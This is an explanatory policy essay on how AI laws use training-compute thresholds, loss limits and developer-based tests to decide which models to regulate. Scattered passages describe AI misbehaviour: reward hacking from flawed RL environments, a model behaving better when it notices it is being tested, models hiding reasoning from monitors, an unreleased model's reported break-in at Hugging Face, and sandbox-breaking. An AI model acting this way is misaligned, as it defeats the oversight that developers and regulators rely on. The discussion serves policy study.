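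A high threshold also exempts small developers, because crossing it is expensive. On the annex's assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 56 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $112 million, and 10^25 operations would cost about $11 million. A university group or a company adapting someone else's model would rarely spend either sum on one training run.

Someone with access to a developer's records can easily check how much compute it used to train a model, but developers have kept these figures secret for competitive reasons. Outsiders' guesses can be far off. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that in 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, that training its Mythos model had taken around 10^27 operations. Anthropic now says that public estimates have typically been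 too high. Under the American state laws, a developer that believes it is under the threshold has no duty to explain how it reached that conclusion, so a regulator that wants to check has to start from guesses like Greenblatt's.

### Where compute and capability come apart

The case for a compute threshold depends on the premise that more compute means more capability. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, disputed this in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that a fixed threshold assumes people can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Better data, better algorithms, distillation and techniques applied after pretraining can replace some of the compute. The essay concludes that the thresholds as written were likely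 to fail.

Each GPT generation before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and by that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would have taken at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips, which the company also needed for serving customers and running experiments. Another reason was that researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

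GPT-5 led Epoch AI's index when it came out in August 2025. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate that GPT-5's training took 6.6 × 10^25 operations is right, a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered the model that led the index.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 about 15 months later. At threefold a year, the same reduction would take about 25 months. Models just below a fixed compute threshold therefore become more capable each year.

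Compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the legal totals, but a small amount of it can bring a large gain in ability. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the change roughly coincides with the turn to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reports that the leading reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

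Developers with less compute can also learn from those with more, either by training on their models' outputs (distillation) or by copying methods that others have already paid to test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", a term from cycling. It estimates that Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

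A reasoning model can answer a hard question better by using more computation at the time of use, which does not count as training. Two customers who use the same model at different settings may therefore have access to quite different abilities. A defender of a training-compute threshold could answer that longer thinking brings out abilities that training had to create first. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, takes roughly this view and treats fine-tuning, prompting and reinforcement learning as ways of drawing out what pretraining created.

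Despite these problems, training compute can still serve as a first filter, which does not have to be exact. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and how often that happens depends on how many of the most capable models fall below the threshold. Until December 2026, the public had only outsiders' estimates to judge this by.

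### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's essay with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since 2023. Loss, the log-perplexity that Pachocki uses, measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, many of them much less, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. He adds that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its research.

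The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. But "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could still be above 10^26, which would be consistent with Greenblatt's guess about Mythos. So Anthropic has shown only that some models good enough to push the frontier forward were below 10^26, not that its best model is.

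The disclosure fits what Anthropic had said before. In March 2025 the company told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour, $20 million to $50 million would buy about 1.8 to 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which would put the model above the European threshold and below the American one.

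Under a law like California's, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs isn't a frontier model, so releasing it doesn't trigger the duty to publish a transparency report, although Anthropic may publish one anyway. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report, cites McCandlish as saying that the rules didn't cover an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face because they relied only on the 10^26 threshold.

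Anthropic supported SB 53 and its threshold of 10^26 operations, which it described as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic's factual claims deserve some credence because it is asking for a rule that would probably affect it more than most, though it is also advertising its efficiency.

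A threshold of 10^25 operations would probably include most of the leading models now. It would also include many that few people worry about, such as Llama 3's largest model, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations and is more than two years old. The revenue test would reduce that problem by excluding smaller companies, but it wouldn't exclude Llama's developer, Meta, because its revenue is too high.

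### Limiting loss instead

Kaplan gave his figures as part of an argument about a different measure. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. One example of a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

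Loss is attractive as a limit because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling the way benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. If new abilities tend to appear as loss falls, it may also signal ones that nobody has thought to test for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and thought loss "much better than just compute", because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Loss reflects those gains, unlike a count of operations.

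OpenAI admits several weaknesses in using loss to measure capability. Developers train on different data and measure loss on different texts, so their figures aren't comparable. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the gap doesn't show which model is better. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, because some text is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's data were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would halve the avoidable error, and so would going from 0.70 to 0.65. Equal reductions in loss would then mean increasingly large gains in ability, and nobody could say how much larger.

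Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of the post, gives the figures. The scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
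| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. If the companies had agreed in 2024 not to train models to a loss below 0.89, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

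The relationship between loss and ability has also changed over time. METR found in November that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, while the index hasn't sped up nearly as much. This makes it hard to translate a limit on loss into a limit on ability, even for one company.

Kaplan also expects developers to distort the loss once it is used as a limit. They could make it look worse without weakening the finished model by changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declines at the end of training, or by adding other goals to the training. This would do little harm to their business, because customers don't choose models by their loss. To score low on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a lie than a manipulated loss.

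Training compute does even worse by this standard. A developer that reaches the same capability with fewer operations stays under the legal threshold. Developers have reason to do this even if they aren't trying to avoid the law, because it saves money.

The objection most relevant to safety is that a limit only on pretraining gives developers an incentive to start from a smaller base model and use far more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores by any available means. As evidence for starting from a stronger base model instead, Kaplan cites an automated check for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through the same round of post-training. Scores, where lower is better, fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku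 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Kaplan calls this preliminary, with good reason. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing that it was being tested, and a model that notices may behave better than usual. Pachocki, by contrast, is worried because stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves human overseers and monitoring software with less to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request, but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

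In place of a single limit, Kaplan proposes a mix of measures:

- pretraining loss, as an early warning,
- an index of general capability, measured on the model after all its training,
- tests of whether the model can evade monitoring,
- the degree to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research people still take part in.

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this arrangement. Developers would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it to build more capable ones, so that safety tests could come first.

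Evaluators inside AI companies matter because the strongest models haven't been released. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. A regulator that tested only released models would have missed the stronger one.

Kaplan's four kinds of evidence are harder to use as a legal test than compute. A developer can calculate compute as a single number before training, whereas most of Kaplan's evidence arrives afterwards and some of it, like the share of research that people do, has no agreed unit. A law could use both, with a low compute threshold to decide which models must undergo tests and an index score to decide which of those get the heaviest duties. Heim and Koessler's argument for using compute as a first filter would still hold, since the threshold would only have to be low enough to include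 every strong model.

### How many models cross each line

The lower the compute threshold, the more models a regulator has to deal with. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have been trained with more than 10^25 operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

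*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% ranges). It expects each year to add more models than the year before. The forecast for 10^26 now looks more doubtful than the one for 10^25. Projecting the compute of past training runs forward will overestimate how many models exceed 10^26 if companies can stay at the frontier with less compute, as Anthropic says it has done.

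Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is steady at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would suit a small regulator, but applying the threshold would require knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. One company's unusually large run would also raise the threshold for everyone else and could exempt equally capable models trained with less compute. If GPT-5 had come out alongside a weaker model trained with 10^27 operations, the moving threshold would have excluded GPT-5.

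### Changing the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, through a delegated act. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators so that the test keeps up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

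European governments have been asking for a higher compute threshold, while Anthropic has been asking American states for a lower one. Both have a point, because Europe's threshold covers a growing number of models that are far from the frontier, and America's misses some that are near it. Raising Europe's to 10^26 would make it miss some of those models too. Keeping it at 10^25 and making it easier to exempt weak models would serve France and Germany's purpose better. The Commission could do that by adding an index score below which the presumption doesn't apply.

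American states have less room to adjust their thresholds. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition of a frontier model, and the legislature must pass any change. Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with ones that follow the distribution of models released in a given period, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. That would at least spare legislatures a vote each time algorithms improve.

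Some researchers would count different compute altogether. The EU's rules leave out exploratory research and failed experiments, but that is where better algorithms come from. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

and "labour" includes the work of AI systems. Suppose AI quadruples the labour. If research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1. If the company quadruples its research compute as well, the factor is 4. Tadepalli argues that this explains much of what METR saw at Anthropic. METR attributed 80% of the company's recent acceleration in research to AI, and after allowing for the extra compute Tadepalli puts the share below half. A limit on research compute would therefore slow progress in a way that a line for single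 training runs can't.

Such a limit needs its own rule for what counts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to separate capabilities work from safety research and narrow product development. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than let companies avoid the limit by relabeling what they do, and they ignore activities that use little compute. The simplest rule they consider would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because companies could then no longer use compute beyond the limit to make models safer. Under either rule, the total covers the whole company and can't be assigned to any one of its models.

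## Whether the test applies to a model, a modified model or a company

Developers start from earlier models, train them further, merge them, copy their abilities into smaller ones and sell the results under several names. A compute threshold for a single training run doesn't fit this practice, because it is based on the idea that each run produces one model with agreed boundaries. A law that singles out highly capable models therefore needs a rule for what counts as one model, or it has to regulate something else.

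### One model from pretraining onward

The European Commission defines a model broadly. Under its 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this approach because providers distil, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to say where one ends and the next begins.

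Companies don't name their products according to the Commission's definition of a model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same pretraining loss, which suggests that they came from one pretraining run. If so, they are a single model under that definition, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's index.

A provider can't restart its compute count by giving a fine-tuned version a new name. If a model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing its risks after release for as long as the model is in use, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

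The drawback of this approach is that a model no longer has one fixed level of capability. Testers can only score a particular version on a particular date, so calling a model one of the most advanced presumably means that at least one of its versions is.

### The model inside the product

Most people use a model as part of a system, such as a chatbot, and a rule aimed at the system may leave the model unchanged. Sun and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over OpenAI's use of personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the chatbot. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, but these did not remove any personal data that may have been embedded in the model.

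The EU AI Act sets duties for both AI models and the systems built on them. A company that builds its own model into its own chatbot has both sets of duties. If it supplies the model to another company, it keeps the model duties, and the company that sells the finished product may have the system duties. A developer outside the EU can avoid the model duties only by clearly ruling out use of the model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider.

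A model that only its developer can use may still count as being on the market. The Commission includes models used in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others or that affect people's rights in the EU. This narrows the Act's exclusion for research models.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models, explains that under the Act, a third party that "substantially modifies" a high-risk system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. That test works for a program that screens job applicants, but it doesn't work for general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose.

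### When someone else's changes make a new model

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission decided that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as a sign of such a change.

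Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 10^25, so a company that fine-tunes the model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider, and one that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP probably doesn't.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a 300-billion-parameter model on about 5.6 trillion more tokens. A company that fine-tunes such a model on 100 million tokens of customer conversations uses about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/50,000 of the threshold. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet it today and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

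If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of one of its general thresholds instead. The costs below again assume $2 an hour for an H100 chip.

| What the modifier knows about the original | The modification makes a new provider above | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $11 million |
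| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.7 million |
| Compute unknown, model has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | $37,000 |

The rule is usually stricter when the modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. A modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is well under a third of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP original, but it would exceed the limit for a systemic-risk model of unknown size. The effect is larger for ordinary models. If the original took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third would be about 1.7 × 10^24, fifty times the limit that applies when the figure is unknown. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, and developers who want customers to build on their models have a reason to share it.

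If the original model had no systemic risk, a new provider's duties cover only its modification and include documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

The Commission uses a fraction because adding a given amount of data to a larger model takes more compute. A fixed compute threshold would make it harder to modify large models than small ones. The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, and it offers no experiments to support the figure.

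The rule can miss dangerous changes that take little compute. Fine-tuning the missing cyberattack material back into Kimi K3.1 Pro would take only a tiny fraction of its original compute. The person who did this could still become a provider under the underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, but a regulator relying on the compute indicator would get no warning. Small additions can also build up. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original model's compute, the total nearly doubles without any of them exceeding the threshold.

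*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes two ways to deal with risky modifications. Lawmakers can require the modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, or they can require the original developer to add safeguards and limit what others may change. The EU does some of each. When a modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute, the EU leaves the original provider to foresee the risk. That is reasonable when customers fine-tune a model on the provider's servers, but much less so when anyone can download the weights.

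When a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers, it isn't obvious who is modifying it. The customer chooses the data, but the provider runs the training and keeps the modified model. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. If so, a business that fine-tunes a closed model through a web service may never count as a provider.

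### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

The compute used to modify a model is only a rough guide to what the modification did. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the model's behaviour before and after the change. They accept that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a different one, so they offer ways to measure the difference and leave the cut-off to policymakers.

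One method uses the Joint Research Centre's test of general-purpose models, which scores four broad mental abilities. The regulator adds up how far each score has moved:

distance = |change in ability 1| + |change in ability 2| + |change in ability 3| + |change in ability 4|

If fine-tuning raises a model from 4.0 to 4.5 on comprehension and from 4.0 to 5.5 on reasoning, and doesn't change the other two abilities, the distance is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single change because it handles a series of modifications better. If two rounds of training each add 1.0 to reasoning, their distances add up to the total distance of 2.0. If three companies modified a model in turn, the sum would detect a gradual change that the one-third rule misses, provided someone compared the last version with the original.

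The other method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions and corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 90% of all the questions. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree about 65% of the time, so the similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71. A score of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

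The two methods can give different results. A modified model might keep the same ability scores but get different questions right. It might also solve the hardest questions for the first time while answering the rest as before, which would raise its ability scores but leave its answers very similar overall.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour ability scores because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. That choice fits the duties about documentation better than those about severe harm. As they acknowledge, a model that has only improved at a few specific tasks wouldn't count as new, and helping to design a pathogen is one such task. Comparing answers within one dangerous field would detect the change. They also suggest later extending the method to measure a model's tendencies, because fine-tuning can make a model more likely to do harm without making it more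 capable.

Testing every modified model would be expensive, and the modifier would learn only afterwards whether it had become a provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also discuss proxies such as the compute and data used, and recommend experiments on how well these predict a change in behaviour. The one-third rule is one such proxy, and these experiments would be the obvious way to check it.

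### Fable and Mythos

According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are two products with the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's classifiers, which are programs that sort requests, block tasks such as generating working attacks and most biology research. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, with Claude Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 handling biology.

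A customer who asks Fable to write an attack therefore gets much less help than one who asks Mythos. If they were judged as separate products, Mythos might count as highly capable in cybersecurity and Fable might not, but the Commission's approach treats them as one model with one classification. Outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested the underlying model before release.

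Anthropic couldn't cite these safeguards to the European Commission as evidence against systemic risk, but it could count them towards its duty to reduce that risk.

This is the right rule, because the duties make a provider keep its safeguards working. If good filters took a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have to test them, and a regulator might not find out if they stopped working well. Companies also change their filters. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new filters just as robust, but a classification that depended on them would need checking after every change.

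When a regulator compares models, it should take into account abilities that a model never acquired, because their absence is a fact about the model's capabilities. For example, during Fable 5.2's training, Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI research, such as designing better language models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5 at these skills.

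### Distilled, merged and grouped models

The Commission's guidelines are unclear about whether a small model that a provider distils from its own large model shares the large model's classification. They list distillation among the reasons for treating a model's development as one continuous process, which suggests that it might. But the large model's training compute need not count towards the small model's, so a provider could reasonably argue that the small model is separate and below the threshold.

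When another company distils a model, the parent model's developer has usually not agreed to it. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, others distil Claude at industrial scale and can reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. The resulting model contains none of Claude's parameters, so it is hard to call it a modified Claude. The one-third rule would compare the distillation with whatever smaller model the company started from. A behavioural test can give opposite results depending on which model the new one is compared with, since it may be very different from its starting point and quite similar to Claude.

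It is also unclear when merging models makes a company a provider. The K2 Team's flagship is one model in the Commission's sense, because the team merged only its own copies. But suppose another company averages the parameters of two open-weight models from different developers, each trained with the same compute. The averaging takes almost no compute, so if nothing else counts as part of the modification, the company is not a provider. If the compute used to train the second model also counts, the modification equals 100% of the original's compute and the company becomes a provider. The Commission's counting rules include the compute behind merged parameters in a model's total, which supports the stricter reading.

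A product that sends questions to several models is easier to classify, because each model can keep its own status. Fable already does this on a small scale, passing some queries to a weaker model as a safeguard. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that these safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Classification is harder when the models are more dangerous together than separately. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer with a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test alone, but together they could plan and carry out something neither could manage.

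Groups of agents raise the same problem on a larger scale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify such arrangements as scaffolding, which changes what a model can achieve without changing the model. A regulator can account for scaffolding by testing the model with the best available, including many copies running at once.

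That solution only works if at least one of the models is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the compute used to run models. None of them would therefore cover a group of only small models, however capable the group was.

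### Regulating the developer instead

To deal with these cases, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a law apply to companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, rather than to particular models. For example, it could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They made the proposal in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, written before Ball joined the White House science office.

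Ball and Ramakrishnan call the model a "leaky abstraction" for the risks of AI development, because some of those risks don't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was meant to prevent both. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight when something goes wrong inside the company. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug usually can't become dangerous in this way after it leaves the factory.

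Their paper also anticipates many of the problems with using compute as the test. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They object to using dangerous capabilities as the test because a company that found one would become subject to the law, which rewards developers for not looking.

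A rule that applies to developers doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. It could require a covered company to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. The company would also report any decision likely to increase capability greatly, whatever the company called the result. These reports would cover unreleased models, such as the one that outscored Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index in November.

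Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law keeps the breadth, generality and human baseline of earlier definitions. It counts only spending on models that developers train on extensive, diverse data, with the aim of performing "a wide range of intellectual tasks" at or above the level of typical human thinking. These criteria matter less here because the sample law applies them to what a company is trying to build, and a company that spends $1 billion a year on general AI can hardly deny that it is trying to build such models.

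### Small firms and harmless models

The main objection is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. At the price used above, pretraining the K2 Team's flagship would cost a little over $2 million. Its developer, a university, almost certainly spends far less than $1 billion a year on such research. Nobody has shown that K2 is dangerous, but a small firm could build a more dangerous model for similar money.

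Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess such models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. They put more hope in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, partly with the help of the leading models. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

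The opposite objection is that a company covered because of its chatbot also makes many harmless models, such as spam filters and small models for phones. How much this matters depends on the duties. Requiring a full safety report for every model would waste much effort, whereas a report on major new capabilities would rarely include a spam filter. A company might also try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

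*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, compares thresholds based on the developer's properties (such as its number of employees), the cost of development (such as training compute), the model's performance (such as benchmark results) and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the experts cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, which "may inadvertently ignore key players", and thought training compute might be the most attractive option. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed in its comments on the draft, as long as lawmakers combined compute with other measures and could update the thresholds quickly.

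The warning applies more to headcount than to spending, because a few hundred people can train a leading model but can't do it without paying for chips. The case for a compute threshold has also weakened since June 2025, now that Anthropic has disclosed how many of its models fall below 10^26 operations.

California's SB 53 combines a compute test for the model with a revenue test for the developer, although an analysis by the California State Assembly describes the law as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such combinations a sensible intermediate step. How many companies a combined test covers depends on whether a developer must meet both conditions or only one. An example with four invented developers illustrates this, assuming a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a spending threshold of $1 billion.

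| Developer | Over the compute line | Over the spending line | Covered if both are required | Covered if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with a model trained on 6 × 10^25 FLOP | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Large company that releases only distilled models below 10^25 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Start-up with one model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP | yes | no | no | yes |
| Small firm that trains a cheap model to design pathogens | no | no | no | no |

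Requiring both conditions spares start-ups the burden but lets a large company avoid it by distilling a model. Accepting either condition closes that gap but also covers the start-up, which may have little money for compliance. Neither version covers the small firm with the pathogen model. Only a test of that model's capabilities would, and someone would first have to know the model existed.

The same choice will arise if the United States creates a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. Lawfare reports that officials are considering one that would cover all frontier developers. Its drafters would have to define a frontier developer, which they could do by spending, by models or by both.
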